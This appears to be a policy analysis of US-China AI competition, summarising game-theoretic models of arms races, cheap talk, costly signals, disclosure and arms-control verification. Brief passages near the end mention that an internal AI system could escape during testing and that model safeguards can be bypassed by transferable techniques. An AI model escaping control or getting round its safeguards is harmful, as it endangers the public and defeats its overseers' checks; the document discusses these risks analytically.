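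*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Suppose that costs range evenly from 0 to 10, that *d* is 20 and that *μ* is 0.1. Only 1 per cent of possible rivals are then committed racers. But a 1 per cent chance of facing one leads every state with a cost below about 0.3 to arm too, which raises the share that arms to 3 per cent. More states arm in response, and the share rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 per cent. A race is certain, although nearly all possible states would prefer that neither side arm.

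For small values of *μ*, this happens whenever the chance that the rival's cost is *c* or less is at least *c*/*d*, for every possible *c*. If low-cost states are rarer than that, the spread can stop before it reaches everyone. It can also stop if both sides know just one state's cost. In the numerical example, restraint becomes possible again if that cost is above about 0.3, as it is 97 per cent of the time. One state could therefore prevent the race by credibly revealing its own motives, even if its rival did not do the same.

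### How talk can prevent it

Baliga and Sjöström then let each state make a nonbinding announcement, "Dove" or "Hawk", before choosing whether to arm. If tougher states said Hawk and gentler ones said Dove, a race would still be certain. Saying Hawk would provoke the rival to arm, so tough states would rather say Dove unless that also failed to prevent a race.

They found a less obvious equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither state gains by changing its own strategy alone. The shares below come from solving their equations for the numerical example.

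| Type of state | Approximate share | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (high cost of arming) | 81% | Dove | Holds back if the rival also says Dove |
| Fairly tough | 11% | Hawk | Holds back only if the rival also says Hawk |
| Very tough (low cost) | 7% | Dove | Always arms |

A very tough state says Dove because it wants its rival unarmed. A fairly tough state cares most about doing the same as its rival, so it says Hawk. If both states say Hawk, both hold back, and if only one does, both arm. A normal state says Dove because saying Hawk would draw it into more arms races. When it hears Dove in return, it knows its rival is not fairly tough, and it can accept the risk that the rival is very tough.

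With these numbers, neither state arms in about 68 per cent of cases and both arm in about 21 per cent. In the rest, a very tough state arms alone against a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race can fall close to zero if committed racers are rare enough, but they may have to be very rare. In the example, reducing committed racers from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raises the share of cases in which neither state arms to about 96 per cent.

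The second premise is therefore too strong, since a bare assurance can change what a rival reasonably believes. But the result shows only that talk *can* work. The same game has a worse equilibrium in which restraint prevails about half the time, and another in which both sides ignore the announcements and arm. To reach the good equilibrium, both governments must interpret the announcements in the same way, which is a lot to expect of Washington and Beijing after so few official talks on AI. More talks might help, since Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

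Talk also leaves normal states open to deception. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's without intending to keep it. They also say that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer racing whatever the other does. Anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and should expect very little from promises.

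### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is informative if a state that did not mean it would be less willing to send it. Governments can spend money up front, for example by building weapons, or make a promise that would damage their reputation if they broke it. Political scientists call the first "sinking costs" and the second "tying hands". Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army does both, because the state pays for it whatever happens and also improves its chances in a war. Fearon adds that such signals can be dangerous, because a state may run a real risk of war to prove that it would fight.

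Signals of restraint are safer but harder to design. Suppose a sincere state has the payoffs of the earlier game, while a committed racer gets 4 from racing alone. If the rival believes a promise of restraint and restrains itself, the racer's payoff rises from 1 to 4, while the sincere state's rises from 1 to 3. The racer would give up more to be believed, so the rival can tell them apart only if the signal requires a larger sacrifice from the racer. Halting a large training run might do this, because a racer loses more from a delay. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman described could be signals of this kind, but only if Beijing could observe them.

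### Why silence is not always bad news

A government that can prove its claims may do so without being asked. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a government's safeguards score anywhere from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and it wants its rival to think well of them. It can prove its true score without effort or risk, and it cannot fake a different one. If it says nothing, the rival assumes the average, 5.5, so a government with a 6 or more will prove its score. Silence then implies a score of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so governments with a 4 or 5 prove theirs too. Those with a 3 follow, then those with a 2, until only a government with a 1 gains nothing by disclosing its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

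If unravelling worked between rivals, neither would need an agreement on disclosure, because each could treat the other's silence as an admission. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews several reasons why unravelling can fail. Proof may be expensive, or the rival may not know whether the silent party can prove anything. The second problem is serious for AI safety, since a laboratory cannot prove that its model has a property for which no accepted test exists.

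Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. Beijing might not want to prove that China's unreleased models were far behind, for instance, if Washington might respond by tightening export controls. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which the informed party prefers to keep the other side only partly informed. In some equilibria, having evidence to show leaves that party worse off than having none. Silence can even benefit both sides. In *Strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that refuses arms inspections. Doubt about whether the country is armed gives it some protection, so it has less reason to build the weapons, though the doubt does not always prevent an attack.

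For AI, the most important reason is that proving one fact may expose another. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would discover which. Suppose the first country gains 2 if it attacks the weak point and loses 3 if it attacks the wrong place. Guessing would lose it 0.5 on average, so it does not guess. After an inspection, it would attack and gain 2. The second country therefore refuses inspection even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army unlikely, it offers too little territory, and they fight.

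Fearon describes a similar real case from before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese army had better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region and knew how much its own had improved. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, so convincing the Russians of Japan's strength might have prevented the war. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

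### Disclosure on conditions

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party's disclosure depends on what the other has committed to do. Each submits a "device", a rule that determines what it will reveal and how it will act, based on the other party's rule. If the rules match, both parties reveal their secrets and carry out the agreed actions. If one party submits a different rule, the other punishes it and tells it nothing. They prove that such rules can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be under punishment, including outcomes that avoid all the waste of war.

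In the territorial example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had already bound itself to offer a fair share and leave the weak point alone. This commitment is the formal counterpart of a reciprocal limit. The first country offers a promise about how it will use what it learns, rather than a secret in return, because both countries already know its strength. This suggests that restrictions on use may matter more than equal disclosure.

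A commitment device is hard to build because each party must be able to read the other's commitment and be sure that it will hold after the secret is out. Computer programs could come close to this by reading each other's source code, but they would have to avoid an endless loop in which each waits to see whether the other will cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the loop by having each program occasionally cooperate without checking, which lets a cheat gain a little. A party would also have to prove, without exposing its secrets, that the code it showed was the code it ran. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

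DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no human institution or AI system now has the necessary powers, and they present their result as an ideal. A treaty is a weak substitute, because if one government breaks its promise about how it will use a secret, the other can stop sharing but cannot take the secret back. They can limit the damage by exchanging information in small steps, taking each step only if the other side behaved well in the last. This works only if each government expects to gain more from future exchanges than from misusing what it already has.

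### Human control of military decisions

In one of two recent US-Chinese understandings on military AI, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US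 relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported that he had said much the same at the White House in September.

Making either statement required almost no sacrifice, and neither came with a way to verify it. The 2024 statement is still more informative because it concerns one decision and both governments put it in writing, so either can quote it against the other. Governments also have little reason to break it. Handing a nuclear launch to a machine would be very dangerous for the state that did it, and the United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep humans involved. But a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that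 purpose in the 1980s.

The temptation to automate is greater in conventional war, where acting faster than the enemy can decide a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to gain that speed. An Epoch Times article, Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. A government that intended to automate much of its fighting could have agreed to Bessent's wording as easily as one that did not.

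The wording is loose, because Bessent mentioned involving humans in both "any" military decision and "major" ones, and the first is a far stricter rule. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the agreement. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

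Beijing can learn from Bessent's interview that the Trump administration is willing to endorse human control in public. This is some evidence that the administration does not plan to reject every limit, since one that did might have avoided the subject. Washington learns less from Xi, because his published words repeated a general line. Neither side learns how the other's weapons work or what its commanders may delegate.

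Domestic law could make the American statement more credible. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. A statute would constrain a president more than a television interview does. Chinese officials could read the statute themselves, but they could not tell from its text whether a particular drone needs a human order before it acts.

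## Whether better information makes a race safer

A government may receive true information about its rival's AI, believe it, and still respond dangerously. The race-or-restrain game could not show this because it offered only two choices. A government that stays in a race must also decide how careful to be, and knowing its rival's strength can lead it to take fewer precautions.

### Trading safety for speed

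*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, with every value from 0 to *µ* equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

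A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity. At *η* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one leads by 0.2, and *η* is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, for an expected payoff below 0.2. It expects half of 0.4, which is 0.2, if it lets the leader win, so it does not try. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would expect from losing. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead divided by *η*. In this example, the leader can be completely safe if it leads by at least 0.5, but must take almost no precautions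 if its lead is tiny.

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team is careful because it will probably win anyway, and a weak one takes risks. With two teams, each sets its safety at *x*/(1 + *η*), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team can win only if the other team is also weak, so the winner is reckless only when both are weak.

The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. In the "no information" column, teams do not even know their own capability.

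| Enmity (*η*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Learning the rival's capability reduces the danger in the first row and increases it in the other two. A larger *µ* means capability matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/*µ*², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/*µ*. Close races therefore become the main source of danger, and teams recognise a close race only if they know each other's capabilities.

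The report's abstract overstates its results. It says that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, but Armstrong and colleagues accept in their discussion that public information can be safer when *µ* and enmity are low. The "no information" case is always the safest, but it hardly applies to rival governments today. In 2013 AI researchers might not have known how good they were, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A government can now have its own companies' models tested, so it lacks information only about its rival.

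### When small leads decide the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is minute. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the set-up for a race between two states but gave the weaker performer a chance. A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety, *k* = *x* − *s*, and its chance of beating its rival is

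Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. A performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. State *i* expects a payoff of

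*sᵢ* × Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) × *sⱼ* × Pr(*j* wins).

If two states know they are equally capable, one that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* loses *ε*/2, because it wins half the time and its AI is then more likely to fail. But its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning is worth *ηs* more than losing. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*mη*), so both states choose that safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more. At an enmity (*η*) of 0.9, they take full precautions when *m* is 1. Their safety falls to 0.44 when *m* is 5 and to 0.22 when it is 10.

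The same equations, solved for unequal states, show how much a known gap between them affects the chance of disaster. The table gives the results for an enmity of 0.9.

| Known gap in capability | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or to cut safety to win if they discover they are close. In this example, most of the increase in safety comes from the leader. When *m* is 10 and the gap is 1, the leader's safety rises to 0.99, but the weaker state's is only 0.21, about the same as in an even race. The risk is still low because the weaker state seldom wins.

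Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that, for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information led to a lower overall risk than private information when *m* was below about 6, and a higher risk above that. However, the extra risk from openness does not keep growing with *m*. If the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether information is public or private, compared with 20 per cent when states do not know even their own capabilities.

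Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a project, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what extra effort would achieve. On this view, rivals should compare capabilities early and be wary of doing so near the finish. Unfounded hype is also dangerous, because a government that wrongly thinks the finish is near will needlessly cut safety.

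They illustrate the model with four historical cases. The missile gap is their example of hidden capabilities and a wide gap, which led the United States to rush. The launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviet and American space programmes were close, and Eisenhower then gave the delayed American satellite project higher priority. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival sped up in response. States that were openly far behind in nuclear weapons mostly accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These examples fit the model but do not test it, because the countries differed in much more than what they knew. The South African case could equally show that a small programme worries few people.

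The basic model probably makes a wide gap look safer than it is. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a trailing state also trains and tests dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect safety too, risk rose in all three information cases, because each state benefits less from its own caution and so takes less care. When states know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's, and the better performer always wins, giving both sides' precautions equal weight lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44. However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable.

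### Restraint that a rival can see

In both of these models, the competitors choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other's choices. A real race lasts for years, so one side can slow down if the other does and speed up again if the other cheats. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this possibility and was prompted by Amodei's call to slow AI development.

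Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (a pause) to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

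The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does. Suppose they start level on the safety threshold and the hazard above it is constant. (For a rising hazard, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant one that would make racing equally valuable.) If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. When the hazard is lower than this, racing is worth the risk even to firms that could trust each other completely. A firm that slows down while its rival always races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, so it will slow down only if the hazard is higher than that. Between these two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria because each firm does best by matching the other, as in the race-or-restrain game.

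With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing together. Faster progress on safety lowers both levels, because pacing then reduces growth by less.

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new model stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time *L*, until the firm deploys it. Each firm paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees the other racing. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, so a firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. For a constant hazard and the numbers above, their condition can be solved for the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

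| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No lag permits it |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag permits it |

Seeing a rival's internal models early helps most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is slight, firms race no matter how well they can see each other, and if it is grave enough, they can pace themselves without seeing much. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that in the moderate case a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. It might let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow its work before release. Even then, joint racing remains an equilibrium whenever there is any lag, so visibility makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

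The model describes firms that maximise profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. A government has more reason for restraint because it should care about the harm a disaster would do to its citizens, while the firms in the model lose only their profits. But a government may also value a lead for its security and accept more risk to get it. The model also assumes that an internal system is harmless until its developer deploys it. A real system could escape or cause damage during testing, so the rival has a reason to want early notice even if it does not fear falling behind.

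The firms also agree on how large the hazard is, but Washington and Beijing may not. If one government thinks the danger is slight, as Eric Xu of Huawei seemed to think it was for Chinese companies, proof that the other is holding back may encourage it to race. Credible evidence about the danger might do more to change its mind.

### When faster detection makes both sides wait

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Racing to Ruin* how quickly each side must learn that the other has stopped. In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees its rival's decision immediately, neither advances further than it would if its rival's technology stood still.

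This result can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's work endangers both in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. In the paper's example, where disaster would take one unit of time on average, this happens when the average detection delay exceeds 15 units. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm still prefers the other to stop first.

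Trust complicates this further, because Fudenberg and Koh allow for the chance that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of 2 units, both can still in effect agree to stop immediately, because neither wants to keep racing for so long while it waits for proof. If the delay falls to 1.25 units, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to hold out for proof. Since both wait, neither stops, and the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. At 0.8 units, a firm that stops can expect a willing rival to follow so soon that racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

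These delays come from putting the paper's example values into its formulas, and they cannot be converted directly into months. Better monitoring could still make two suspicious governments worse off for a while, if each becomes confident that it can wait for the other to slow down first. An agreement to slow down on the same date would avoid some of this waiting, though each side would still have to think the other likely enough to comply.

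### An experiment with a visible rival

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as companies in a technology race. In each round, each participant chose "Safe" development, which advanced one step, or "Unsafe" development, which advanced one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied participants split the prize.

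Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, and that each person's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction.

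When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants reacted to each other. Among those who had played Safe in the previous round and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that position also mattered is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter after a round in which both had played Safe. That result was barely significant, and in another version it was not significant. Being ahead did not have this effect among participants who had just played Unsafe.

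These were exploratory findings, which the researchers had not set out to test, and they do not prove that one round's choice caused the next. They are also weak evidence about how governments would behave. The participants played for small sums over about nine rounds, while governments consult advisers and face pressure from companies and voters. The setback also hurt only the participant who took the risk, whereas the worry about AI is that one country's disaster would harm others.

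The experiment did not test disclosure, because every participant always saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. It offers modest support for the idea that people match a rival's behaviour when they can see it. Disclosure could therefore encourage either precautions or recklessness, depending on what it reveals about the rival.

### Position and restraint

The models' apparent disagreement about transparency arises mostly because they study different kinds of information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study information about position, meaning how capable each side is compared with the other. This helps when the gap is wide or the race is not very decisive. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* mainly studies information about restraint, meaning whether a rival is holding back and taking precautions, which helps when each side is willing to hold back as long as the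 other does.

The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrates the value of restraint that both sides can verify. At *m* = 10 and an enmity of 0.9, the two equal states each choose a safety level of 0.22 and expect a payoff of about 0.12. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.55. But if one secretly lowered its safety from 1 to 0.82, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 86 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.72. In a race this close and decisive, each state therefore needs evidence precise enough to reveal a fairly small cut in the other's precautions, which general assurances about safety would not provide.

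A rival's precautions matter to a state even when the two have no agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a state lowers its own safety when its rival cares less about a disaster and so cuts corners. If Washington or Beijing wrongly believes the other is indifferent to disaster, correcting that belief should make both more careful. Information about how seriously a rival takes disaster is also less likely to set off a sprint than a comparison of capabilities.

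Comparing positions would be risky for the United States and China, because neither knows how far apart their internal models are. Whether a gap of several months is wide also depends on how decisive the race is. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle everything should fear a disclosure that the race is close, but there is little to fear from it if many countries will benefit from AI over decades. Agreeing to compare positions only when the gap is wide would not remove the risk, because a refusal would then suggest that the gap was narrow.

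In practice, it is difficult to show restraint without revealing one's position in the race. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* learn whether a rival is pacing by looking at its capability, which also shows its position. A government could reveal less by proving only that none of its models exceeds an agreed level of capability. If that level were well above what either side had reached, the proof would reveal little about who was ahead, but both could still race for some time before the limit constrained them. A lower level would restrain them sooner but reveal more to each about how close the other was.

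## Why each side keeps its AI secret

The claim's third premise is that evidence good enough to check a promise tends to reveal other information too. For example, proof of a state's restraint can also show its position in the AI race. If the premise is wrong, rivals have little need to limit what they share, because each could let the other's experts inspect its laboratories without giving away other secrets.

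Political scientists have studied the problem most closely in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) extends Fearon's puzzle about war to weapons. Rivals could agree on the terms that an arms race would lead to anyway and save the cost of arming, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to give inspectors enough access to verify compliance because of what else the inspectors would learn. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, since a state can prove its compliance by granting that access.

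### How much a state can safely show

In their model, one state (the builder) could secretly acquire a new weapon, and the other (the watcher) could respond by attacking or arming too. The two states can instead agree that the builder will not arm and the watcher will make concessions in return. In a closed deal, the watcher relies on its own satellites and spies. In an open deal, the builder also admits inspectors or reports data, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict.

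An open deal has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement, as Coe and Vaynman call it, is that detection must be likely enough that the builder would rather comply than cheat. The security requirement is that the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Some invented numbers show how the two can conflict. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 10 units over time, and each side values a payoff in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. A conflict would leave the watcher with 5 units and the builder with 3.5, and destroy 1.5. A secret attempt to arm reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 units and has a 30 per cent chance of success in each period. Once armed, the builder could get 8 units.

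By cheating, the builder stands to gain 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 3.5) − 0.1, or 1.115. It puts at risk its reward for complying, which can be at most the 1.5 that a conflict would destroy. It loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. Compliance is therefore better when

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*τ*) × 1.5 ≥ 1.115,

which requires *τ* to be at least 0.75.

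The builder can also break the deal openly, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. This option is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3.5) − 0.1, or 4.265. Let *W* be what the watcher would get from a conflict that it started while the builder was still open to inspection. The deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it, and there are only 10 units to share:

1 + 0.9*W* + 4.265 ≤ 10.

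(The 1 is the value of the current period, before either side can act.) *W* can therefore be at most 5.26. Inspections that raised the watcher's prospects from 5 to 5.3 would make the deal impossible.

The next table assumes that the watcher already detects 30 per cent of attempts through its own spying, and that the builder loses whatever the watcher gains from inspections.

| Watcher's gain from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the builder can safely allow |
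|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 79% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 84% | 74% |

No level of inspection meets both conditions in the last row. The detection needed also rises from row to row, because a watcher that would do better in a conflict can spare less to reward compliance.

As the first row illustrates, some deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except whether the builder is cheating, however fast the builder could arm and however much it would gain. Perfect inspections would reveal any cheating at once, so the watcher would be no worse off than without a deal. On Coe and Vaynman's account, speed raises the amount of inspection a deal requires, but a deal becomes impossible only when that inspection exposes too much. This counts against the common argument that AI moves too quickly for agreements.

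How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the weapon and partly on what other secrets the state keeps in the same place. Weapons that are small, look like civilian goods, and can be produced quickly at many sites take more intrusive inspection to count.

### Palaces, battleships and mobile missiles

Iraq is a clear case in which weapons inspections risked exposing other secrets kept in the same place. The Iraqi government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and a deal would have spared both sides a war. But Saddam Hussein lived in the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while it was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him.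 He mainly obstructed visits to sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman reject the more common explanation, that Saddam kept others unsure about his weapons to deter Iran. They may dismiss it too strongly, because Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had feared inspectors would show Iran where to hit Iraq hardest. If he was telling the truth, he faced the same trade-off, but with Iran as the enemy.

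Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused to allow this. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". He was worried that France would find out, a friendly country that relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

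In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place. American officials then concluded that they could not accept the same inspections at home. The two countries banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after narrowing what inspectors would see. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals had resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Officials who cite national security may therefore be trying to avoid embarrassment, and AI companies have the same temptation.

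Although the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending in the past two centuries, they do not show that secrecy is the usual reason arms control fails. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, blames Washington's reluctance to confront states that break agreements, and doubts that hostile governments will ever limit the weapons they consider critical. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating only because punishment follows, so a state that never punishes gains nothing from better inspections. Both explanations can be right, because secrecy can keep governments from signing an agreement, and unpunished cheating can ruin it if they do sign.

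### What an AI disclosure could give away

An AI laboratory has at least six kinds of information that a rival could use. Nobody has measured how quickly the harm from disclosing each kind would fade, so the table's last column gives rough estimates.

| Information | Who would be harmed | How quickly the harm fades |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone attacked with an unsafeguarded copy | The lead fades in under a year, but the copies remain |
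| Training methods | The developer, and its country's lead | Months, as others rediscover them |
| Level of offensive capability | The discloser's cyber and intelligence services | Months, until newer models replace the old ones |
| Security flaws | The developer, its users and owners of affected software | Soon after repair, if repair is possible |
| Data-centre sites and layout | The host country, in a war or a sabotage campaign | Years |
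| The fact of being behind | The trailing government and its companies | When they catch up, if they do |

Weights are the most dangerous item because a thief needs only enough chips to run them, whereas someone who steals a missile design still has to build the missile. The file is also small. Qwen3-235B's 235 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months, so a single theft would advance a Chinese developer by less than a year. But if thieves could take every new model, the American lead would disappear.

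Good methods are harder to steal in bulk, but an engineer can explain a useful training trick in a conversation. They also spread without theft. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its method private. DeepSeek published a comparable model and an outline of its own method four months later, so a disclosure of OpenAI's method in October 2024 would have saved DeepSeek at most a few months.

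The harm from revealing offensive capability is less certain. If Beijing learned that an American model could break into a certain kind of power-grid software, it could fix the software, and American spies would lose a way in. Chinese households would be safer, and so would American households that depend on the same software. A government might even want its rival to know it could strike back. Scores from a cyber test also reveal much less than a list of the flaws the model found.

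Security flaws can be weaknesses in a model's safeguards or in the laboratory's defences. A laboratory can fix a flaw in its network within days, although an intruder may already have copied the weights. Safeguards are harder to repair. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no company could yet make a model that fully resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. A technique that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so disclosing it can harm companies that had no part in the disclosure.

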